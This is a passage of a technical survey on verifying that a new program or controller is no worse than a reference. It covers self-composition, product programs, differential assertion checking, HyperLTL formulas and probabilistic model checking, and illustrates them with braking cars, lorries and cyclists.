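The technique of running two copies as one system comes partly from computer security. A program is non-interfering if its public outputs don't depend on its secret inputs. One run can't establish this, because the property concerns what would have happened with a different secret. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) turned it into a requirement on single runs of a combined program. They take a program P, make a copy P′ with all its variables renamed, and run P followed by P′. P is non-interfering if, whenever the two copies start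 with equal public inputs, they end with equal public outputs. This construction is called self-composition, and it allows any standard proof method for single programs to be used to prove non-interference.

The starting condition determines which pairs of runs the proof covers. Barthe and colleagues give the example of a program that reports whether a typed code matches a secret PIN. Its output depends on the secret, so it violates non-interference, but a bank may consider this acceptable. To allow it, they compare only pairs of runs in which the code matches the PIN in both or in neither. When comparing controllers, the starting condition is that both copies have the same starting state and exogenous inputs. The copies contain different controllers instead of different secrets.

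Because the copies share no variables, it makes no difference to the results whether they run one after the other or take turns. But it makes a large difference to the proof. Suppose the tool analyses the controller's whole journey before starting on the reference's. By then, all it has left of the first journey is what the invariant recorded, so the invariant must describe exactly where the car ended up. For a car that brakes for n seconds from gap d and speed v without stopping, this is

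gap = d − nv + (n − 1)f₁ + (n − 2)f₂ + … + f₍ₙ₋₁₎

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the values of f in successive seconds. The tool then needs a similar formula for the reference, which starts braking at a different time, and a proof that one formula never gives a smaller value than the other. When the copies move in step, two inequalities and the 40-metre condition are enough, and nobody has to work out where either car stops.

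A product program combines the two copies into one program and can interleave them in this way. Barthe, Crespo and Kunz introduced the general form in *Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (2011). According to *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (2022), this form reduces a proof about two programs to standard reasoning about one while keeping the argument relational. It covers self-composition as a special case. *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* also traces proofs that follow both programs in step to Nick Benton's relational Hoare logic (2004), which is used to reason about pairs of programs without first merging them.

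Building a product program requires deciding how to align the two copies, which is difficult when their loops have different lengths. Controllers are easier to align because both copies usually go through one cycle of sensing and acting per time step. The combined program is also larger. *Relational Symbolic Execution* (2017) points out that the basic construction duplicates every command, even a shared one that adds 1 to a variable. In its experiments, no technique was always best. Product constructions also assume programs without randomness, as *Coupling proofs are probabilistic product programs* (2016) notes, so comparing failure probabilities requires other methods.

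#### Matching positions instead of times

Sometimes the two copies need to be compared at the same position rather than at the same time. Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, consider two cars that start from rest at distance 1 from a wall and accelerate towards it at rates of 1 and 2. The second car hits the wall harder, at a speed of 2 compared with about 1.4 for the first. The fact that it is faster at every moment doesn't prove this, because it also arrives earlier, so the first car has more time to gain speed.

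Kolčák and colleagues stretch time for one car so that both cars pass each point on the road together, and then compare their speeds there. They added this as a proof rule to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with digital control. Without the rule, KeYmaera X treats the two cars one after the other and has to solve each car's equations of motion explicitly. Solving them explicitly works for constant acceleration but fails for two objects slowed by different kinds of drag, because the solutions contain exponentials and logarithms that the prover can't express.

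The rule was used to verify several models from the car industry. It was meant to prove claims like "braking earlier in an emergency gives a lower collision speed." Such a proof can also reduce testing. If it shows that raising a parameter always makes a car less safe, engineers can test only the highest setting they intend to allow.

### When one run is enough

Some comparisons don't need a second copy. In the ten road conditions, holding course avoids a collision only in conditions 6 to 10, so a ban on collisions that holding course would have avoided is the same as a ban on collisions in those five conditions. A recording of controller B hitting the obstacle in condition 6 is therefore enough to show that it broke the rule.

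The same simplification is possible whenever the reference is fixed and deterministic, the plant model is known, and the record of a run includes its starting state and all the exogenous inputs. The reference's loss is then a function g of the recorded circumstances, and the requirement becomes

loss in the run ≤ g(starting state, exogenous inputs)

This is a property of a single run, with a limit that varies with the circumstances. Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision has this form, with the modelled driver's impact speed as the limit. In the braking example, an engineer can compute g for each starting state and sequence of f values by simulating the reference, then check the controller's recordings one at a time. The reference remains as part of the specification.

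Hidden inputs can make it impossible to tell from a recording whether a controller broke the rule. For example, if the recording of B's collision omits the road condition, it fits both condition 5 and condition 6. More sensors don't always help, because what a car can measure may depend on what it does. If a car measures grip only by braking and hits the obstacle without braking, its recording doesn't show whether a braking reference would have stopped.

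An unknown plant has the same effect. Suppose a manufacturer fits the braking controller to many models of car and doesn't know how strong their brakes are. It can't compute g, because it can't simulate the reference. The proof with two copies still works, because it holds for any values of f that don't depend on the car's speed or position. The manufacturer can therefore know that the controller is no worse than the reference on every such car, even if it can't tell whether either would stop a particular car in time.

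A requirement that one controller collide no more often than another is a comparison of averages, so no single run or pair of runs can show that it has been violated.

### Failing only where the old version failed

Software developers face the same problem each time they change a program. They want to know whether the new version has introduced a failure, but they often have no complete specification to check it against, so they can use the old version as the reference.

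Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, make this precise using assertions, which are conditions that a programmer expects to hold at particular points in a program. A new version has a differential error if there is some input on which the old version can run without violating an assertion while the new version violates one. If there is no such input, the new version is relatively correct. The check is a small program of its own. It gives both versions the same input, runs them, and requires that

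old version had no failure ⇒ new version had no failure

If a version can behave in several ways on the same input, one must also decide which runs to pair. Lahiri and colleagues mostly avoid this decision by giving both versions the same sequence of choices.

Their main example is a routine that copies text from one area of memory to another. The old version reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, while the new version checks first. To prove the new version safe on its own, a programmer would have to state where each memory area ends, how that relates to the size the caller passes in, and what remains true throughout the loop. For the comparison, the programmer only has to put the assertion Valid(address) before each memory access and can leave Valid undefined. The tool then proves that the new version accesses only addresses that the old version also accesses,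 so the result holds whichever addresses are valid, just as the braking proof held without a value for f. When the tool compares the versions the other way round, it finds a counterexample with a size of 0 and an invalid source address, which only the old version reads.

The tool also searches for relational invariants. It pairs each variable in one version with its counterpart in the other and proposes that they are equal, or that one is no greater than the other. Then it repeatedly discards whatever it can't prove. This was enough for six of seven small examples with loops, and the other needed an extra condition written by hand. The braking example would need one too, because the search would propose both inequalities but not "the same state, or a gap below 40", which is not a comparison between matching variables.

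Lahiri and colleagues then used the comparison to filter warnings about null pointers, a common cause of crashes. They took 127 versions of seven C programs:

| Method | Versions with warnings |
|---|---|
| Analyse the new version alone | 110 |
| Compare it with the old version | 50 |
| Compare, assuming without proof that called procedures don't fail | 22 |

They confirmed that two of the warnings were real bugs caused by the changes. They followed each loop for only two rounds to keep the analysis manageable, so even the middle row could miss a bug that first appears in the third. The missing warnings also don't mean that the new versions are safe, because the comparison is designed to leave out any failure that the old version shares. This suits a developer who wants to know what today's change broke, but not a regulator approving the product for the first time.

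De Angelis (2016) reports a common observation that relating two similar versions of a program is often easier than proving the new one correct. This advantage depends on the similarity, and a learned driving policy and a simple braking routine may share nothing but the plant. In that case, there may be no simple invariant relating the two.

Relative correctness puts programs in a partial order, with the fully correct ones at the top (*Relative correctness*, 2016). In the ten road conditions, controller A ranks above the policy of holding course. Controller B introduces a new failure and is not comparable with that policy. Unlike the tuberculosis treatments, programs in a partial order can't form a cycle in which each one beats the next.

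The relation also changes how to test. According to *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016), the only inputs that matter are those on which the old program was already right. A new program may pass many comparative tests because it often succeeds or because the old one often fails, and the number of tests passed doesn't distinguish these cases. When a controller is compared with a reckless reference, the reference's failures are the more likely explanation.

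### Equivalence is a stronger requirement

Many tools for comparing versions check the stricter property that both give the same outputs. Proving this for two similar programs is called regression verification, after work by Godlin and Strichman. It suits a programmer who has tidied up code without intending to change its behaviour. A variant, difference verification, saves effort by exploring only the part of a program where a change could have introduced bugs. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions* (2023) narrows this part further by leaving out changes that can't affect the property of interest.

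An equivalence check would reject most improvements to a controller. In the braking example, on a road where f is always 6, the controller's car stops 20 metres from the obstacle and the reference's car stops 8 metres away. Both stop safely, so the controller is no worse than the reference, but it isn't equivalent because the cars stop at different points. Equivalence also requires a new controller to reproduce every collision of the old one.

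Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three grades of equivalence:

- **Full equivalence** requires both versions to finish on the same inputs and give the same outputs, including any old bugs.
- **Partial equivalence** requires agreement only on inputs where the old version finishes.
- **Conditional equivalence** requires agreement only where the old version behaved correctly, which leaves room for a bug fix.

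Even conditional equivalence would reject the braking controller if the tool compared stopping distances, because the two cars stop safely in different places. If the tool compared only whether each car hit the obstacle, the controller would pass, and the check would be the same as relative correctness.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (October 2026) requires the new version of a component to accept every input that the old one accepted and to return the same result. If the new version could accept fewer inputs, a developer could pass the check by having it refuse the difficult ones. The paper also points out that checking each version separately against a loose specification isn't enough. For example, two programs that both return a number between 0 and 100 may still return different numbers for the same input.

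#### Describing only what matters

A large program has many functions that call one another, and analysing all of them at every call takes too long. Charalambous and colleagues replace the old version of a function with a contract, a short statement of what the function requires and guarantees. Their example is a function that trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version mistakenly left the height untrimmed, and the new one fixes this. If the calling program reads only the width, a contract that specifies only the trimmed width is enough.

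A verifier first confirms that the contract permits everything the old version does. It then confirms that the new version agrees, on the outputs that matter, with everything the contract permits. The new version must therefore agree with the old one on those outputs, so the method is sound. A language model writes the contracts, but a wrong contract can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier rejects any contract that the old version doesn't satisfy. A loose contract can still cause false alarms, since it may permit outputs that the old version never produces.

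Charalambous and colleagues tried this on 272 pairs of C programs from a public benchmark. Without contracts, their checker reached a verdict on 70 pairs. According to the benchmark's labels, 56 of those verdicts were correct and 14 were false alarms. Some of the alarms were justified, because nine pairs labelled as equivalent turned out to differ. On the other 202 pairs, the checker ran out of time or hit an error. Adding contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the language model. Only 7 to 11 of the additional verdicts were correct, and nearly all the others were false alarms.

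The correct additions were all pairs whose versions really did differ, so the contracts helped expose more regressions but did not help prove any more pairs equivalent. The checker judged only one pair equivalent that was labelled as different, and those two versions agree on every input for which the old one finishes. This is a good record for avoiding false assurance, but the checker still gave no verdict on more than 60% of the pairs, which were small programs written for testing.

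#### Upgrading industrial controllers

Factories run conveyors and robot arms with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that repeat a fixed cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs. Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, check whether an upgraded PLC program still does everything the old one did. Their tool translates both versions into Petri nets, which are diagrams of steps and transitions that can represent parallel activity. It then cuts each net into short paths and tries to match every path in the old version to one in the new. Two paths match if they run under the same conditions and change the data the same way. The new version may have extra paths, so the tool checks for containment rather than equivalence.

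They tested it on 80 programs from OSCAT, an open-source library, and compared it with an established tool, verifAPS:

| Program class | Average length | Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar | verifAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 lines | 1.43 s | 5.45 s |
| Simple | 40 lines | 1.54 s | 7.2 s |
| Medium | 60 lines | 3.01 s | 11.23 s |
| Complex | 90 lines | 6.12 s | 28.3 s |

The tool took 1 to 14 seconds on average to detect faults planted in the upgrades, including one type that verifAPS couldn't detect. An expert needs 3 to 5 minutes to test such a program by hand. A positive answer from the tool is a proof, but a negative one may be a false alarm that somebody has to investigate. For example, it rejected a harmless rewrite that split one loop into two.

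The paper's main example shows how containment differs from "no worse". The old program moves items from one conveyor to another with a robot arm. The upgrade adds a safety guard sensor and locks the arm unless the guard is in place. With the guard missing, the old program would move the arm and the new one would not, even on the same items. The tool still reports that the new version contains the old one, because it ignores variables that only one version has, including the guard sensor. This is reasonable for checking whether the old function survives the upgrade. But the check doesn't establish that the guard makes the machine safer, and it would presumably give the same answer if a faulty sensor kept the arm locked all day.

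The tool handles only whole numbers and yes-or-no values. It doesn't support timers, so it couldn't check a rule such as "stop the belt if the sensor stays blocked for two seconds".

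## Which run of the reference should each run be compared with?

In the braking example, the obvious choice was to compare each run of the controller with the run of the reference that had the same starting state and the same road surface in every second. The choice is less obvious if other road users react to the car, if the model leaves some events undetermined, or if the two runs reach the same point at different times.

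### Traffic that reacts

Suppose a controller slows down to let a van merge in front of it, and the car behind gently bumps it. The reference would have held its speed. If we replay the van's recorded movements alongside the reference, the van drives into the reference's car, so the gentle bump counts as no harm. But a van driver who saw no gap would probably have waited. If the van waits, the reference has no collision, and all the harm from the bump counts against the controller.

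The road surface is exogenous, so an analyst can copy it from one run to the other. The car influences the van's movements, so the analyst can't copy those in the same way, but can keep the van driver's rule for responding to other vehicles, along with anything random in it, such as her reaction time. "The same environment" can therefore mean the same inputs or the same response rule.

Results from nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recordings of real traffic, show how much this can matter. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes the simulator's two modes. In one, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. *CaRL* (2025) gives scores in both modes for the recorded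 human drive and for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple rule with a model trained on recorded traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and reward progress, safe distances and comfort, but a collision reduces the score to zero.

| Test set | Other vehicles | Recorded human | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | repeat the recording | 93.5 | 92.8 |
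| Val14 | follow the simple rule | 80.3 | 92.1 |
| Test14-random | follow the simple rule | 75.9 | 91.6 |
| Test14-random | follow the learned model | 94.3 | 90.6 |

Compared with the human drive, the planner is slightly worse in replayed traffic, much better when traffic follows the simple rule, and worse when a learned model controls the traffic.

Much of the drop in the human's score is probably an artefact. The simulator steers the car along the path the human originally took, so the car can't react when another vehicle does something new. On Val14, the human's score for avoiding collisions falls from 98.8 to 85.6, while the planner's barely changes. A fair comparison in reacting traffic needs a reference that can also react. The learned traffic may also give the human drive an advantage. On Test14-random, *Plan-R1* (2025) reports a score of 94.0 for the human drive in replayed traffic,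 almost the same as in learned traffic. The learned vehicles probably behave much as the real ones did when the tested car follows the recorded path.

The simulated traffic's response rule can also change which of two planners scores higher when both planners react. On a harder test set, Peng and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with PlanTF, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers. PDM-Closed scored higher under the simple rule, 75.2 to 60.3, but lower in learned traffic, 67.3 to 73.4. Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners exploit the simple rule, and PDM-Closed is itself an extension of that rule. The learned traffic resembled real traffic more closely on their measures, which is a reason to trust the result in learned traffic more. These scores are averages, but a run-by-run comparison depends on the response rule in the same way.

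#### What the environment is allowed to do

Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2015), in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret*, calculate the effect of such assumptions in a small game. They measure a controller's regret, which is how much more it could have scored if it had known in advance how the environment would behave. The controller chooses left or right, possibly many times, and its score is its long-run average. On the left, the environment either keeps sending it back, for an average of 0, or lets it through to a place worth 2. On the right, the corresponding averages are ½ and 1. The smallest regret that a controller can guarantee depends on the environment:

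- **Any response is possible: 1.** The environment may block the left forever even though it would have let the controller through on the right.
- **The response at each place never changes: 0.** The controller tries the left once and, if the environment sends it back, goes right from then on.
- **The inputs form a fixed sequence: ½.** Always going left is best, but it scores 0 if the left never opens, when going right would have averaged ½.

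Hunter and colleagues recommend a fixed sequence for disturbances that don't depend on the system, which would include the weather. They recommend unchanging responses for an environment that is fixed but partly unknown, such as a road network where snow has closed some roads.

Other drivers fit neither description well. An analyst without a model of them could require the controller to do at least as well as the reference against every possible response rule. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) defines dominance between strategies this way, but also requires the dominant strategy to do strictly better against at least one rule. Hardly any controller would meet even the analyst's requirement, because one possible rule is to ram any car that brakes early.

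Comparing on the same inputs can also be too lenient when several controllers interact. In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, Finkbeiner and Passing (2022) describe two programs that must each eventually send a message. They call a program's strategy dominant if it succeeds on every input sequence on which some other strategy would have succeeded. Waiting for the other program's message before sending one's own is dominant, because if that message never arrives, the joint task fails anyway. Yet if both programs wait, neither ever sends a message. Two driverless cars that each let the other go first at a junction would likewise be stuck, and neither would be at fault given what the other did.

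For safety requirements, such as never colliding, two dominant strategies are always dominant as a pair. For other requirements, Finkbeiner and Passing propose a stricter test that also compares how soon each strategy makes progress. Under a technical condition, programs that each pass this test will succeed together if success is possible.

### Every run of the reference, or some run?

Even after the analyst has fixed the inputs, a model may allow several outcomes because nobody knows enough to rule any of them out. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, and the model allows her either to ride straight on or to swerve:

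| Cyclist | Reference | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rides straight on | passes safely | hits her |
| Swerves | hits her | passes safely |

HyperLTL is a logic for stating requirements on several runs. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single run with symbols such as □ ("at every step") and ◇ ("at some step"). Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Hyperliveness*, explain that HyperLTL adds the quantifiers ∀π ("for every run π") and ∃π ("for some run π"). One way to write "no worse than the reference" is:

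∀π ∀π′: (C_π ∧ R_π′ ∧ □ in_π = in_π′) → (◇ crash_π → ◇ crash_π′)

C_π means that the controller drives in run π, and R_π′ that the reference drives in run π′. The middle condition gives both runs the same inputs, including the starting state. The formula then requires that if the controller's car ever crashes, so does the reference's, for every such pair of runs. A weaker version requires only one suitable run of the reference:

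∀π ∃π′: C_π → (R_π′ ∧ □ in_π = in_π′ ∧ (◇ crash_π → ◇ crash_π′))

The first formula is false in the cyclist example because the controller hits the cyclist when she rides straight on, and the reference has a run in which it passes her safely. The second formula is true. We can pair the run in which the controller hits her with the run in which she swerves and the reference hits her. We can pair a run in which the controller passes her safely with either run of the reference.

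If the loss is a number, the first formula compares the controller's worst outcome with the reference's best, and the second compares worst with worst. The first is so strict that the reference fails it when compared with itself, because the reference hits the cyclist in one run and not in the other. The second is lenient enough to accept a controller that hits a cyclist riding straight on, even though the reference would have passed that cyclist safely.

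To catch that harm, the analyst can treat the cyclist's choice as another exogenous input and require it to be the same in both runs. Each run is then again compared with a single reference run, and the controller fails verification. But this works only if her choice doesn't depend on the car. If she swerves because the car comes too close, the analyst needs a rule for how she responds to it.

The choice of formula has a different effect when the reference allows more than one action. For example, a "careful and competent" driver might reasonably brake or change lanes. The first formula requires the controller to do at least as well as the better option in each situation, while the second only requires it to match the worse one.

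### A rule for picking the matching run

The first formula suits the product construction, in which a tool analyses the two systems as one. Coenen and colleagues point out that checking formulas with only "for every" quantifiers has no higher computational complexity than checking ordinary LTL. The memory needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A single pair of runs can refute such a formula.

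No single pair can refute the second formula, because a different run of the reference might still match. A tool has to show that the controller has a run that no run of the reference matches. The standard method does this by constructing the complement of the system's behaviour, a description of everything the system can't do. The complement can be exponentially larger than the system, and Coenen and colleagues call this method "completely impractical for realistic systems". *AutoHyper* (2023) presents a tool that automatically checks formulas like this one, whose quantifiers alternate. But the tool works through states one by one, so it can't handle systems as large as those the older tool MCHyper can check when the quantifiers don't alternate.

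Coenen and colleagues avoid the complement by treating the second formula as a game. One player extends the controller's run a step at a time, and the other extends the reference's run and tries to keep the two matched. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, the formula is true, because the strategy produces a matching reference run for any run of the controller. In the cyclist example, the second player can win by making the cyclist swerve in every run of the reference.

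If an engineer supplies a strategy, a tool can replace "some run of the reference" with "the run that this strategy picks" and check the resulting formula, which has no quantifier alternation. A bad strategy makes the check fail, so it can't lead to a false proof. Software can also search for a strategy, though the search may take doubly exponential time.

The method can fail to prove a true formula because the strategy can't use information about the future. Suppose the cyclist moves left or right now, and the road may turn icy a few seconds later. The controller hits her in every case. The reference hits her if she went left and the road turns icy, or if she went right and it stays dry. Whether or not the road freezes, some run of the reference matches, so the second formula is true. But no strategy can reliably pick that run, because it has to move the cyclist without information about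 whether the road will freeze.

Coenen and colleagues deal with this by adding a prophecy variable, an extra input that predicts something about the future. Here it predicts whether the road will freeze, and the runs have to match only if the prediction is right. The strategy can now move the cyclist left when the prediction is ice and right when it isn't. This doesn't make the requirement easier to satisfy, because the formula also covers the case where the prediction is right. The prediction must concern only the controller's run. If it concerned the reference's run, the strategy could win by making the prediction false.

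Some true formulas still cannot be verified with these variables, though this never caused a problem in Coenen and colleagues' experiments. Good predictions are harder to find automatically than to check. *AutoHyper* reports that finding them automatically has worked only for very small systems. According to *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025), the predictions and the winning strategy together form a certificate that is easy to check, even for formulas with many alternations. If the open events also have probabilities, the quantifiers must range over schedulers too, as in Dimitrova and colleagues' highway example.

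### Runs that reach the same event at different times

A faster controller may do everything the reference does, only sooner. *Relational Test Tables* (Weigl, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory production line in which a crane carries work pieces to a stamping machine. In the old program, the crane waits while the machine stamps a piece, but in the new one it uses that time to carry another piece from the magazine to a conveyor belt. Comparing the two programs cycle by cycle would show a difference as soon as the crane moved during stamping.

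A relational test table solves this by letting the engineer pause either run. A paused program ignores its inputs, keeps its state and repeats its last outputs, which computer scientists call stuttering. Each row of the table describes one phase and how the two runs must be related during it. The crane's table has four main phases:

1. Both programs run and must behave identically.
2. The old program pauses while the new one makes the extra trip, which the table describes movement by movement.
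3. The new program pauses until the old one has finished waiting and both are in the same internal state.
4. Both programs run and must behave identically again.

Weigl and colleagues combined the two crane programs into a single program with 726 lines and 72 variables, and a model checker verified the table in 5.66 seconds. They had first shortened the programs' timers, so applying the result to the real machine assumes that longer waits wouldn't change anything else. In a smaller example, a new version of the stamping program can detect a faulty imprint and stop until an operator releases it. The old version has no such error state, so the table pauses it in the meantime.

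Pausing works well for a machine whose workpieces stay in place until it is ready for them, but it can mislead in traffic. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road at second 10, when the faster car has already passed the crossing and the slower one is reaching it. If the analyst pauses the faster car's run just before the crossing until the slower one catches up, both cars appear to meet her, although only the slower one does. The analyst should align runs by clock time for hazards that move independently of the car.

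For a stationary hazard such as a wall, aligning runs by position can be better. Kolčák and colleagues do this to compare the speeds at which two cars hit a wall. Their rule requires both cars to keep moving forward, because a car that stops or reverses is at the same position at more than one time. The rule also compares only runs in which both cars reach the wall, so if one car brakes to a stop before it, a proof about impact speeds doesn't count the avoided collision as an improvement.

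### When the comparison ends

The analyst also has to choose a horizon, the time at which the comparison stops. In Kolčák and colleagues' example, the car with acceleration 2 hits the wall at time 1, and the car with acceleration 1 hits it at about 1.41. If the slower car is the reference and any collision counts as a loss of 1, the faster car's harm is 1 when the comparison stops at time 1.2. When the comparison stops at 1.5, the harm is zero because both cars have crashed.

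A longer horizon can also reveal harm. Suppose an obstacle appears and the reference brakes but still bumps into it after 3 seconds, for a loss of 1. The controller swerves into the opposite lane and avoids the obstacle, but hits a truck after 9 seconds, for a loss of 5.

| Horizon | Controller's loss | Reference's loss | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
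| 10 seconds | 5 | 1 | 4 |

At 5 seconds, the controller seems to have prevented a collision. The nuPlan simulations always last 15 seconds, so a collision in the sixteenth second would not affect the score.

If the horizon is very short, every controller passes. Finkbeiner and Passing found a similar weakness in an earlier version of dominance. That version limits how many steps a strategy may take without making progress, and if the limit is too low, every strategy counts as dominant.

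If later losses are given less weight instead of being cut off, the result still depends on a choice, which is now how quickly the weight falls. If it falls by 10% each second, the truck collision counts for about 1.9 and the bump for 0.7, so the controller still does harm. If it falls by 25% each second, they count for about 0.38 and 0.42, so the controller no longer does harm.

Another option is to have no horizon. The symbol ◇ sets no deadline, so both HyperLTL formulas above cover runs that never end. But a finite recording in which only the controller has crashed can't prove a violation, because the reference might still crash later. The analyst also has to show that the reference stays safe forever, for example because its car has parked and nothing can hit it. These formulas also treat a crash next year the same as one today.

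The verdict doesn't depend on the horizon if the controller is no worse at every step:

∀π ∀π′: (C_π ∧ R_π′ ∧ □ in_π = in_π′) → □ (crashed_π → crashed_π′)

Here "crashed" becomes true at the first collision and stays true. The braking controller meets this requirement because its car is always at least as far from the obstacle as the reference's. A controller that has the same collision half a second earlier than the reference fails. The swerve into the truck meets the requirement, because it comes after the reference's bump and the requirement does not account for severity. To reject the swerve, the analyst would have to compare the total losses at every step.

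## How are the failure probabilities of two controllers compared?

To compare averages, an engineer computes each policy's failure probability and subtracts one from the other, without having to match the controller's runs with the reference's. This is straightforward if the model assigns a probability to everything that can happen. If the model leaves some of the environment's choices open, each policy has a range of failure probabilities, and there is more than one way to compare two ranges.

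### Two policies and no open choices

If a policy fixes every action in an MDP and nothing else is left unspecified, the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. To find the probability of a crash, a tool writes one equation for each state. The equation sets the crash probability from that state equal to the average of the crash probabilities from its possible next states, weighted by how likely each next state is.

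Suppose a car is following a lorry. In each second, the lorry carries on ahead with probability 0.90, turns off with probability 0.09 and brakes with probability 0.01. If it brakes, the controller crashes into it with probability 0.2 and otherwise stops safely. Let x be the probability of an eventual crash while the car is still following. Then

x = 0.90x + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.2

which gives x = 0.02. The reference keeps a shorter gap and crashes with probability 0.5 when the lorry brakes, so its x is 0.05. The controller's failure probability is 3 percentage points lower.

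The engineer can solve the two chains separately, because the difference depends only on the two results. A realistic chain may have millions of states, with one equation for each, but the equations are linear, and programs called probabilistic model checkers solve them routinely.

### When the environment chooses

Suppose now that the probability of the lorry driver braking gently rather than hard is unknown. The MDP leaves that choice to a scheduler. Controller D reacts well to hard braking but is slow to notice gentle braking. The crash probabilities below are invented.

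| The lorry brakes | Reference | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Hard | 6% | 4% | 1% |

The claim that a controller is "no more likely to crash than the reference" can mean at least three things. Let F_con(σ) and F_ref(σ) be the crash probabilities of the controller and the reference when the environment follows scheduler σ.

| Reading | Requirement | Controller C | Controller D |
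|---|---|---|---|
| Worst against worst | max F_con ≤ max F_ref | passes (4% against 6%) | passes (5% against 6%) |
| Worst against best | max F_con ≤ min F_ref | fails (4% against 2%) | fails (5% against 2%) |
| Same environment | F_con(σ) ≤ F_ref(σ) for every σ | passes | fails if the lorry brakes gently |

A controller that passes the worst-against-best comparison also passes the same-environment comparison, and one that passes the same-environment comparison also passes the worst-against-worst comparison.

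D passes if we compare only worst-case crash probabilities, even though it more than doubles the risk when the lorry brakes gently. If 80% of lorries brake gently, replacing the reference with D raises the crash probability from 2.8% to 4.2%. The same-environment requirement rules D out. C crashes less often than the reference whatever the odds of gentle and hard braking.

As in the cyclist example, the reference doesn't pass the worst-against-best comparison with itself, because its worst-case failure probability (6%) is higher than its best-case one (2%). The comparison is still worth trying because it doesn't assume that traffic treats both cars alike. Human drivers might cut in more often in front of a driverless car, for example, because they expect it to give way. A controller that passes is no more likely to fail than the reference, even if traffic treats the two cars differently.

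The three readings agree when the reference's failure probability doesn't depend on the environment, since its best and worst cases are then the same. For example, if the reference is not making the trip, its crash probability is zero whatever the lorry does.

### One scheduler can act as two environments

A natural way to check the same-environment requirement is to put the two systems side by side in one MDP, with one start state for the controller and another for the reference. The engineer then asks a tool whether, for every scheduler σ,

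P_σ(crash from the controller's start) ≤ P_σ(crash from the reference's start)

The two controllers may face different environments, even though this requirement uses a single σ. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, prove that the requirement is equivalent to one with a separate scheduler for each start state. A scheduler may base its choices on the whole history of a run, including where the run began, so we can combine any two schedulers into one that follows the first in runs from the controller's start and the second in runs from the reference's start.

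In the lorry example, the combined scheduler makes the lorry brake hard in front of controller C and gently in front of the reference. The side-by-side model therefore compares C's worst case with the reference's best case. C crashes with probability 4% and the reference with probability 2%, so C fails the comparison.

Forbidding the scheduler to use memory doesn't solve the problem. If the two systems have separate copies of every state, the current state reveals which system is running. If they share states, the restriction forces the scheduler to make the same choice in the same state, but it also excludes any lorry driver whose braking depends on what happened earlier.

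Considering only schedulers without memory or randomness can also change the verdict. Gerlach and colleagues checked seven small robot mazes to see whether one starting point gives at least as good a chance of reaching the goal as another, however the scheduler chooses the robot's actions. In four mazes, the answer was yes under this restriction but no for schedulers in general.

### Giving both cars the same lorry

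Comparing the two controllers in the same environment requires a joint model. The model has one start state, each state describes both cars, and each choice by the environment applies to both cars. For example, if the scheduler makes the lorry brake hard, the lorry brakes hard in front of both cars.

Dimitrova and colleagues build a related model by extending self-composition to MDPs. Each state is a pair of states, one from each system, and the probabilities are products of the two systems' probabilities. Since the model allows a different action in each copy, they add conditions on the runs that make the two schedulers make the same choices. In their highway example, these conditions apply only until the two runs first look different, after which the schedulers may choose differently.

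A joint model has the opposite fault of giving the environment too much information. Suppose we compare a controller with an identical copy of itself. Each car independently ends up close to the lorry with probability ½, and braking causes a crash only if the car is close. A scheduler that can use both cars' positions can make the lorry brake only when the first car is close and the second is not. The first car then crashes with probability ¼ and the second never crashes, although both run the same program. A real lorry driver could not do this, because there is only one car behind the lorry.

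Dimitrova and colleagues point out that a combined scheduler can do everything separate schedulers can and more. A proof that covers all combined schedulers therefore also holds for separate ones, but a failed check may be a false alarm.

Using the same random noise in both copies removes this false alarm, because the two cars are then always both close or both far. With different controllers, the cars' positions can still differ, and a scheduler can exploit the difference.

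Another remedy is to make the scheduler "blind", so that it must choose the same sequence of moves whatever happens to the cars. This is the right model for an exogenous input such as the weather. However, blind schedulers can make the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance of it. Dimitrova and colleagues use a blind scheduler in their proof that checking formulas of their logic is undecidable. If the number of steps is fixed, a tool can try every sequence, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

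If the lorry driver reacts to the car behind, the analyst again has to supply a model of that reaction. Without one, the scheduler could single out the controller by making the lorry brake hard only in front of cars that keep a long gap.

### Rewarding one crash and penalising the other

Gerlach and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation that existing tools do well. For a joint model, it works as follows:

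1. Unfold the model by adding to each state a record of which cars have already crashed.
2. Give a reward of +1 when the controller's car first crashes and −1 when the reference's car first crashes. The record ensures that each crash counts only once.
3. Find the scheduler that maximises the expected total reward.
4. Compare this maximum with zero.

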